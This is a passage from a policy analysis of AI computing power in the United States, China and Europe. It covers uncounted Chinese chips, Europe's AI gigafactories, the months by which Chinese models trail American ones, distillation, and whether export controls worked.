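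Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Its coverage of China is clearly much lower. The five Chinese sites account for less than 2 percent of the compute in the database, so it is even less suitable for calculating national shares than the 2025 list of supercomputers.

Satellite coverage of China could improve quickly, because the official figures show where to look. More than 80 percent of the country's intelligent computing power is in eight hub regions, according to CGTN. Hanso's map of the programme marks ten data-centre clusters within those hubs, including Horinger and Wuhu. Images of every large site in those clusters would test the official total far better than images of the five sites studied so far.

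### Electricity as a limit on hidden chips

Electricity use puts a rough upper limit on how much AI compute both the official statistics and the chip counts could have missed. *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (王, 2026), citing a National Energy Administration publication, reports that China's computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of 19.4 GW for all computing, including ordinary servers.

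Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, or about 2.9 with Epoch AI's standard allowance for cooling and other losses. Data centres typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so average use is about 2.1 kilowatts. At that rate, 1.6 million H100e would use 3.3 GW, or 17 percent of the electricity. That share is plausible because ordinary data centres still do most of China's computing.

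Half the electricity could have run about 4.7 million H100e if it had gone to AI, and all of it could have run 9.4 million. The United States had about 13.6 million at the end of 2025. China could have matched that only with chips much more efficient than Huawei's, such as Nvidia's newest models, which need less than half as much power per H100e. Electricity alone therefore doesn't rule out China having matched the US total, but smugglers would have had to bring in millions of those chips, and the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling is 1.6 million H100e.

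## Europe's share

Pilz and colleagues found that the EU's share was roughly 5 percent, or 50,000 H100e, in March 2025. This figure covers only member states, so it leaves out the United Kingdom and Norway. In Epoch AI's later update, Norway had 1.8 percent. The United States, China, the EU, Norway and Japan together had 96.6 percent, so the UK had at most 3.4 percent. It probably had much less, because that remainder also includes every other country.

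The newer customs data gives only an upper limit on Europe's share. Epoch AI's shares for the United States and China leave about 18 percent of the compute supplied since 2022 for the rest of the world, which includes Japan, Malaysia and the Gulf states as well as Europe.

Two other estimates put Europe's share at about 5 percent in 2026. The think tank Bruegel estimates that the EU has 5 percent and the United States 78 percent, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tomorrow's market today* (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from a group of AI policy thinkers, estimates 5 percent for a wider Europe that includes Norway and the UK, down from 6 to 7 percent in early 2025. By that estimate, the EU alone has less than 5 percent.

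Even 5 percent may be too high. Europe 2031 expects the region to have about 2 GW of AI data centres by the end of 2026. It puts the world total at about 30 GW at the start of the year, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the total would reach about 66 GW by the end of the year, and Europe's share would be about 3 percent. The true share could be higher, because Europe 2031's list leaves out ordinary cloud data centres that contain some AI chips. If the world has roughly 40 million H100e in autumn 2026, a share of 3 to 5 percent is 1.2 to 2 million, compared with almost 1.5 million at Colossus 2, the largest American site.

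### Fast supercomputers, few AI chips

The EU's share of the world's capacity fell from about 11 percent in November 2020 to 3 percent at the end of 2024, in the Epoch AI data that de Soyres and colleagues charted. EU capacity grew more than 13-fold in those four years, but American capacity grew about 65-fold. The 2020 figure depends on very few machines, since the EU's total rose by more than half in November 2020 alone.

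Europe's strength was in public research machines, but companies have since built larger ones. Public bodies such as universities controlled 60 percent of AI supercomputing capacity in 2019 but less than 20 percent by 2025, according to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025). The most expensive government systems cost about $600 million, while companies were paying up to $7 billion for theirs. Most of the companies spending that much were American.

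A high ranking in scientific computing is now a poor guide to AI computing power. Germany's JUPITER ranked fifth on the TOP500 list in November 2026, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. Yet JUPITER is equivalent to about 24,000 H100s, or 1.6 percent of Colossus 2.

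From 2013 to 2024, private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States, compared with about $50 billion in the EU and $28 billion in the UK, according to Haag. In 2025 the EU attracted $8 billion in private AI investment and China $5 billion, yet China has far more compute. One reason is that these figures mostly cover investment in AI companies, whereas the largest cloud companies buy chips with their own revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, while the European Commission's InvestAI plan aims to raise €200 billion over several years.

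The EU trails the United States much further in AI computing than in computing generally. In 2024 the EU added 1.6 GW of data centre capacity of all kinds, 28 percent as much as the United States, and the UK added 0.2 GW. But in 2025 the EU had only about 6 percent as much AI supercomputer capacity as the United States.

### Electricity prices, grid connections and finance

High electricity prices can't explain much of the gap, though they are often cited as a cause. A megawatt-hour cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, the newest AI chips could use that much electricity to generate about $8,540 in rental income at Amazon's list prices. If European power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than American power, the difference would equal less than 1 percent of that income.

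Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre and found that a year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, more than the $441 million cost of a doubling in its electricity price. They estimate that a large project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in the UK and 42 in Germany. If delay cost as much in Germany as in the United States, the extra 18 months would cost roughly $800 million, or 8 percent of the site's lifetime value.

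Much of the delay comes from the grid. Connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more in the rest of the UK, and some developers have reportedly left Germany for Belgium because of the queue. The EU has plenty of generating capacity, at 1,125 GW compared with 1,293 GW in the United States. Some European countries are faster. France has prepared sites for large AI data centres, and Finland would overtake the United States in the model if American projects took a year longer. The national timelines are rough medians that exclude the time spent finding land and getting planning permission.

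The European Council on Foreign Relations blames finance instead. Banks lend against predictable income, and nobody can say with confidence what an AI chip will rent for in five years. The think tank wants Europe to create a public market price for computing power, as it has for electricity, so that developers can borrow against future sales.

Grid delays help explain why so few AI chips are in Europe, and finance helps explain why Europeans own so few of the chips that are there. American cloud companies and European developers both have to wait for a grid connection when they build data centres in Europe, but the American companies can pay from their own cash, while the European developers also have to find a lender.

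### How much of Europe's compute is American

The evidence on ownership is indirect. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of the value was 56 percent. Projects with no identifiable operator made up another 25 percent of that value, so the American share could be anywhere from 56 to 81 percent.

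That range covers every country except the United States, uses investment as a stand-in for compute and stops in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 70 percent of the European cloud market, though that market includes a lot of non-AI computing. Together, the two figures suggest that American companies control roughly 60 to 75 percent of the AI compute on European soil. If Europe hosts 5 percent of the world's AI compute, European organisations control only 1 to 2 percent of the world total. Public supercomputers barely change this, since JUPITER is at most 2 percent of the European total.

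In a worldwide count, Oxford University researchers likewise found 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*. Earlier work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which Richardson and colleagues discuss, mapped the chips in public clouds by territory, so it shows the share each territory hosts rather than the share it owns.

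A European-owned data centre may hold chips that belong to American companies. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a European Commission assessment that Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease new European colocation space, where customers install their own servers. Data centre owners like these contracts because they recover their investment faster.

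European governments can regulate any data centre on their territory, whoever runs it. But the United States claims authority over American companies abroad and can legally require them to hand over data stored in Europe. Which government prevails in a dispute would depend on enforcement and on what the company chose to do. American firms also design nearly all the AI chips, so even a fully European operator depends on them for replacements.

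### What Europe has built and funded

The EU's existing programme consists of 19 "AI factories", which are public supercomputing centres that support companies and researchers. They are in 16 countries and represent an investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU. Even if all the money went on chips, it would buy only about 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The most advanced of these centres have up to 25,000 processors and can develop only "middle-range AI models", according to a legal text from the Council of the EU (2025).

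The planned "gigafactories" are meant to be larger. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) call for up to four medium sites with at least 75,000 H100e each and up to three large ones with at least 100,000 each. EuroHPC JU based these minimums on Europe's best machine, JUPITER, rather than the world's best, and set them at three to four times JUPITER's size. The minimums are in H100e, so about 40,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would be enough for a large site.

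The table compares these plans with some private sites that *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy* (Soares, 2026) describes. The conversions for private sites assume 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip.

| Site | Status | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | Operating | 24,000 |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | Under construction in July 2026 | almost 25,000 |
| Nscale for Microsoft, Sines, Portugal | First stage | 32,000 |
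| The same site, expanded | From 2027 | 165,000 |
| One large gigafactory, first phase | Seeking bids | at least 40,000 |
| One large gigafactory, complete | Depends on later funding | at least 100,000 |
| All seven gigafactories, complete | Depends on later funding | at least 600,000 |
| Colossus 2, United States | Operating | 1,475,000 |

A complete large gigafactory would have about 7 percent of Colossus 2's current compute, and all seven together would have about 41 percent. The first Colossus reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and the compute of the largest site has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Bidders may build more than the minimum, but they get no extra EU money.

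The expanded Sines site would be larger than a minimum-size gigafactory. It also shows why location is a poor guide to control, since the site is in Portugal, but a British company runs it and Microsoft is the customer. Mistral, the French AI developer, is a clearer case of European control. It plans to use 13,800 Nvidia chips in a data centre near Paris.

Construction of the gigafactories hasn't begun. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025. That December, while the Commission was still preparing the call for bids, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), as updated on 5 November, sets deadlines of 3 December 2026 for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. El Derecho's *Bruselas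 amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports an extension to 30 December for large sites, but the November update doesn't include it. Winners should start operating within 18 months of signing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

Each gigafactory should cost at least €4 to 5 billion. The EU will buy computing time rather than pay for construction. It will spend up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match that amount. Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is firm, because the rest depends on the budget after 2027.

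Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that some bidders doubt they will find enough other customers, because they say very few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. EuroHPC JU allows American cloud companies to be major customers, and the services they sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from its sovereignty rules. The EU could therefore subsidise a European-owned site used largely by American companies.

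### Own capacity or access to allies' capacity

Supporters of European capacity worry about depending on American decisions. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* reports that European leaders fear any part of US policy could change in a deal with China. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's compute. It proposes a target of 15 percent of world compute by 2031, still below Europe's share of world GDP, which is roughly 25 percent.

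That plan relies partly on attracting American AI companies to build in Europe. This would raise the share of compute hosted in Europe much more than the share Europeans control. Hosting the chips would give European governments some bargaining power, but less than if European companies also owned the chips and ran the software.

The opposing case starts with cost. The Center for European Policy Analysis estimates that European independence in cloud computing and AI would cost close to $600 billion over a decade, GZERO Media reports. Four American companies are spending more than that in 2026 alone, so even this sum might not be enough for Europe to keep up. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, Keynes likens hopes of catching up with €800 billion to a jogger's dreams of Olympic sprinting.

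Europe also has bargaining power that doesn't depend on building more data centres. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race* argues that such strengths count most in coalitions, because other countries supply much of the remaining chipmaking equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want democracies to pool sites, power and capital. But they don't treat access to American chips as a reason for allies to stop building data centres, and they urge Europe to speed up permits and grid connections.

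The disagreement is partly about what Europe needs the compute for. Europe seems unable to match the United States, but it would need far less compute to keep essential public services and research running through a dispute. The gigafactories' 600,000 H100e would roughly double the compute Europeans control today, provided European customers can use the new capacity.

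## What a lead in computing power does for AI models and their use

The United States hosts about six times as much AI compute as Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about three to eight months. A country's total compute affects its AI models only indirectly, through how many chips each developer gets, how the developer divides them between experiments and training, and how many are left to serve users.

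### From a country's chips to one developer's

In both the US and China, many companies split the country's AI chips, according to *Why America Wins* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. But the American total is much larger. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

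The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, including rented chips, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* instead gives this figure as the ratio between the two countries, which the chip counts put at about six. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives it as a ratio of training compute. A ratio of 16 between leading developers is possible with a ratio of six between countries if the leading American developers' share of US compute is about two and a half times as large as the leading Chinese developers' share of China's. In August, the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) put the American advantage at only about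 10 times.

Money explains much of the gap. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025, and estimates that export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. On those figures, American companies would have bought about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones (4 × 1.6).

China's government could strengthen one developer without adding chips by giving it chips that other Chinese companies now use. Half of the 4.6 million H100e that Chinese companies can use would be 2.3 million, more than the largest American site has. But the other companies would lose those chips, and many are H20s or Huawei chips at scattered sites, which are better suited to inference than to one huge training run.

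### From chips to a finished model

Training one model takes only a small part of a country's compute. Epoch AI gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and an estimate of a tenth of that for DeepSeek's R1, which came close to it on some tests. If an H100 achieves 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The number of H100s needed to train o1 in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) is then:

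4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million) ≈ 13,000

That is 0.3 percent of the compute Chinese companies can use today. A run ten times as large would take about 3 percent.

Most of a developer's compute goes on experiments rather than final training runs. Researchers try out ideas on small models, then check whether they work on larger ones before committing to an expensive run. A developer with ten times the compute can test more ideas, and test them at larger scale. Chinese developers can skip some of this work by copying published methods, but Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

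Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the best-known Chinese model of 2026, in July. The White House says Moonshot trained it on Nvidia GB300s rented in Thailand, according to Fist and colleagues. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, Heffernan reports. If the White House is right, K3 is evidence of what a Chinese developer can do with the newest American chips, not with Huawei's.

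### How far behind the best Chinese models are

To estimate the lag, analysts usually take a Chinese model's test score and look up when an American model first reached it. The results depend on the tests:

- Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses its own set of benchmarks.
- The UK's AI Security Institute used 70 tests of hacking skills, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*.
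- Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, looked at how long a task models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Some of them compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

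| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
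| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

The lag is shortest on the day a new model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. K3 had been 95 days behind at its release. If Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as planned, and no other open model overtook it, the lag reached about 195 days before K3.1 Pro replaced it, and averaged almost five months over that period. Figures from release day therefore make Chinese developers look closer than they usually are.

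All these estimates also measure the lead from the public release of American models. ChinaTalk adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. When K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. A week later, British and American government testers found a wide gap in hacking, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

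| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws exploited to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which would otherwise have blocked some of this work, and they stress that they ran only a few tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model at least four months behind overall and probably six. He noted that a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

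How far K3.1 Pro trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also depends on the index. On the one Raschka used, K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives their scores on Artificial Analysis's main index as 47 and 65. Artificial Analysis recently changed that index, and Chinese models do somewhat worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

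The Next Web (2026) reports a smaller number from Stanford's AI Index, a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. It is based on scores from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Heffernan gives the scores in March 2026 as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. A difference of 39 points means that people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. According to Epoch AI, people prefer GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper version, equally often.

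### Converting a compute gap into months

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage should put American models about 13 months ahead, twice the 6.5 months it actually finds. A conversion of this kind has three steps:

1. Use past models to estimate how much a given increase in compute raises a model's score.
2. Work out how many points a 16-fold increase is worth.
3. Divide by the number of points the best models gain each month.

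A sixteen-fold increase in compute is four doublings, so the institute's result implies that each doubling is worth a little over three months of AI progress. A year of progress is then worth about as much as a 13-fold increase in compute.

This assumes that developers in both countries are equally good at turning compute into better models, and that the past relationship still holds. It also assumes that the 16-fold gap has lasted long enough to affect today's models. If the gap was smaller when developers trained those models, the expected lead is shorter.

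Another way to do the calculation is to ask when a developer with less compute can reproduce what the leader has now. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, while the developer's own supply grows:

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly reduction in compute needed × yearly growth in supply)

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed falls. An older estimate is threefold a year, while *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher figure. One reader of that analysis considered 16- to 26-fold reasonable, if slightly high. If the developer's supply grows 2.5-fold a year, like the world's, a 16-fold gap gives these lags:

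| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Lag |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 17 months |
| 16-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

At the fastest rate, the compute gap would produce roughly the lag Epoch AI observes, with no separate effect from distillation. But that rate may itself include distillation, since it measures how much less compute later models need to reach an old benchmark score by any method.

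The institute's figures have also changed. In August, Fist and colleagues put the compute advantage at tenfold and the actual lead at 8 months, and cited an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about 7 months. Together, these imply a lead of about 15 months from a tenfold gap. The later estimate was 13 months from a 16-fold gap, so the 13-month figure is a rough guide at best.

### How much distillation explains

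American developers increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and learns from what works. They now use more than half their compute for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese developer can skip part of that trial and error through distillation, which means collecting answers from the finished American model and training its own model to imitate them.

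A September report by Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Distilling from American models saves Chinese companies compute because American chips generate the answers, and other Chinese developers can then distil from the resulting model, as CNAS (2026) explains.

The Institute for Progress attributes about 6.5 of the 13 months to distillation, equivalent on its scale to a fourfold increase in compute. Epoch AI also guesses that distillation is equivalent to having several times more compute, though probably not ten times. It cites the open model Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, partly thanks to distillation. The two estimates aren't independent, because both draw on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models.

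Those experiments also show that distillation doesn't remove the need for compute. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. A developer that lacks the compute to train and run a large model therefore gains less from copying one.

Some observers think distillation has a smaller effect. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic detected very mixed. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, and pointed to original research that American researchers recognise.

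ChinaTalk, by contrast, thinks Chinese developers would lose more than 6.5 months if they couldn't follow American ones. Chinese developers also benefit from ideas that leak or appear in public, and from specialised training data and practice tasks, which often get much cheaper a few months after American companies first pay for them. Blocking distillation wouldn't stop these benefits, because they don't depend on access to Claude or ChatGPT.

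### Serving users and running experiments

Heim argued in April 2025 that a lead in total compute matters less for producing the best single model than for the other things a country can do with AI, such as running experiments and using models widely. He compares compute to factories. A company with one production line can still build a flagship product, but a competitor with ten can make more products and try out more new designs. He also likens AI systems to employees. With ten times China's compute, the United States could put ten times as many to work in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. At the more recent ratio of about six, it could put about six times as many to work, if American and Chinese models need equal compute for the same work.

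Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones by the end of 2025, but they still trailed on Epoch AI's index that December, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145. Chinese models have never been less than four months behind on the index. A shortage of compute may therefore hold back the best Chinese models more than he expected, perhaps because it limits experiments.

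There is good evidence that Chinese developers lack computing capacity. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions because it was short of compute, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. Zhipu delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, had already said that the gap with American AI might be widening. Moonshot's case alone is weak evidence, because a popular launch can overwhelm any company. But the price of H200 servers in China had tripled in a year, and Tencent expected its model training to slow, which suggests a wider shortage.

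Chinese companies also have fewer users and much less revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. Having less compute is only one reason, since many Chinese developers also charge less and give their best models away.

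The advantage in experiments could matter more as AI systems do more of the research. A developer with more chips can run more of these systems to improve its next model. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap between models even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

### The case that compute matters less

Chan told the committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence mattered. But he thinks Chinese policymakers are competing in several other areas, including efficiency, adoption, robotics and chipmaking, where Huawei's progress matters most.

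Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency because they have few chips. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only some of a model's weights for each token, so a large model needs less arithmetic. DeepSeek has reduced the computation needed to handle long texts, and Moonshot and Alibaba store weights in only 4 bits each. These methods let a country serve more users with the same chips. They don't necessarily narrow the gap with the United States, because American companies can adopt any method Chinese developers publish.

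Open models are a stronger challenge to Heim's argument. Whoever downloads a model supplies the chips to run it, so Chinese models can spread abroad without using China's compute. Airbnb's customer service, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware.

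Use doesn't necessarily bring revenue, though. Closed models accounted for 96 percent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Running the best open models also still takes a lot of hardware. Mozilla's setup for K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, so most companies will have to rent access from someone who has that many.

In robotics, China's advantage is in manufacturing. Unitree, a Chinese company, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, argues that AI in Chinese factories will generate data for improving later models, and that chip controls are poorly suited to stopping this. So far, though, the evidence is mostly about robots and plans to collect data rather than better models. Chan himself considers American companies the leaders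 in self-driving cars and among the pioneers in AI models for robots.

China also generated over twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and added more than 430 GW of wind and solar capacity, according to Fist and colleagues. If that new capacity produces a fifth of its maximum on average, it could run about 40 million H100e of Huawei chips, more than 40 times what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The extra electricity therefore does little for Chinese AI while chips are scarce, but it could matter much more if China solves its chip shortage while American data centres are still waiting for power. New American transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build.

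In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian objects that many claims about Chinese advantages mistake resources for useful capabilities and ambitions for achievements. This objection applies to spare electricity, which doesn't improve a model by itself. It applies less to open models, which people already use on a large scale.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Two recent changes will test how much Chinese developers depend on American models and chips. First, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block distillers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Second, in November the United States began restricting the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad.

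If the Institute for Progress is right about distillation, the lag should grow during 2027 from about 6.5 months towards 13. A lag that stayed at four to seven months would suggest that Chinese developers can make up for missing compute in other ways, provided both restrictions worked. They may not work, because resellers in China still offer access to Claude, and a model's code and actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

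If the lag grows, comparing developers could help separate the effect of losing rented chips from that of losing distillation. Alibaba and Moonshot reportedly rely more on data centres abroad, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips. A slowdown mainly at Alibaba and Moonshot would point to the loss of rented chips. A similar slowdown at all three would fit the loss of distillation better, though a general chip shortage could also cause this.

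Heim's argument needs a different test, because it is about how much AI a country can use. Continued rationing by Chinese AI companies would support it, especially if their models were good enough to attract more customers than they could serve. Chan's view would gain support if Chinese factories showed large productivity gains from AI, or if Chinese models won a large share of paid use abroad, even while those models trailed the best American ones by six months.

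## Judging policy when China's computing power is uncertain

ChinaTalk argues that without a credible figure for China's compute, judgements about export controls and the American lead "can only be based on hunches". That is true of some decisions, but others would be the same anywhere in ChinaTalk's 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the compute Chinese companies can use.

### How many hidden chips would change the ranking

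Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China has about 10 percent. To reach half the American level, or 36 percent, China would need uncounted chips equal to about 26 percent of the counted world total. The highest smuggling estimate is 1.6 million H100 equivalents, or about 8 percent of that total of roughly 20 million.

| Hidden chips added to China's total | Percent of counted world total | China's new total | American lead |
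|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 7.2 times |
| Lowest smuggling estimate | 1.5 | 11.5 | 6.3 times |
| Highest smuggling estimate | 8 | 18 | 4 times |
| Highest estimates of smuggled and rented chips | 17 | 27 | 2.7 times |
| Enough for half the American level | 26 | 36 | 2 times |
| Enough to draw level | 62 | 72 | None |

The shares run to June 2026, but the smuggling estimate and the 20 million figure stop at the end of 2025. By June the world total was probably about 32 million H100e, and 26 percent of that is 8.4 million. Smugglers would have had to bring in four times as much in six months as the highest estimate for all previous years. The table may also count some smuggled chips twice, because the 10 percent figure draws on customs records that probably include a few of them.

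The test adds hidden chips to the world total, but smuggled Nvidia chips are already in that total, probably counted under a country such as Malaysia. All countries other than the United States and China have about 18 percent of the total. If every one of those chips were in China, China would have 28 percent, still less than two fifths of the American level. For China to reach half the American level, about 5 percent of the world's chips would also have to be in China but wrongly recorded as being in the United States.

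Uncounted Chinese-made chips would add to the total, but 8.4 million H100e is more than nine times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If China's chips used as much power for their performance as Huawei's do, a 36 percent share would also require about 24 GW on average, more than all of China's computing centres used in 2025.

The ranking is reliable, at least when compute is measured by arithmetic speed, and some arguments depend only on the ranking. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) quotes the old shares of 75, 15 and 5 percent to argue that "middle powers" lack the compute for rival models and should pool their resources. That argument holds at any plausible figure for China. Other decisions depend on the size of the lead, which is much less certain.

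### Did the export controls work?

Supporters and opponents of the controls both cite Huawei's output. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues in a policy paper that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic credits the controls for part of that lead and blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation for keeping Chinese developers close.

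Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, takes the opposite view and argues that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to build alternatives. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The author compares the controls with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts.

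The two sets of figures are compatible. At the average speed Epoch AI expects of Huawei's 2026 chips, 572,000 of them equal about 340,000 H100e, or 3 percent of the world's new supply in those six months. Huawei's shipments grew less than twofold in a year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold grew about 2.5-fold. Unless Huawei's average chip became much faster, its share of new computing power fell. The satellite comparison is also weaker as long as Chinese chipmakers depend on foreign memory and equipment. American rules aren't the only reason Huawei is selling more, because Beijing has also held back imports of the H200.

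A verdict on the controls needs a different number, the compute China would have had without them. The H20 allows a rough calculation of one part of it:

1. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, Epoch AI estimates, and got about 220,000 H100e.
2. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s.
3. The limit on chip speed therefore cost China about 500,000 H100e.
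4. Smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

Smuggling made up for a little more than half of the loss at the low end of the range and three times the loss at the high end. The true loss was probably larger than 500,000, because without controls Chinese companies could have bought more chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. But two people with the same sales data can still disagree about whether the policy worked if they use different estimates of smuggling.

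Epoch AI's range also supports opposite views of enforcement. At the low end, most illegally moved chips have already led to an indictment or an investigation, and smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the compute inside China. At the high end, investigators have missed most of the trade, and smuggled chips make up more than half of that compute. An agency deciding whether to assign its staff to smugglers or to cloud companies would need to know which end is closer to the truth.

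### The chip bills before Congress

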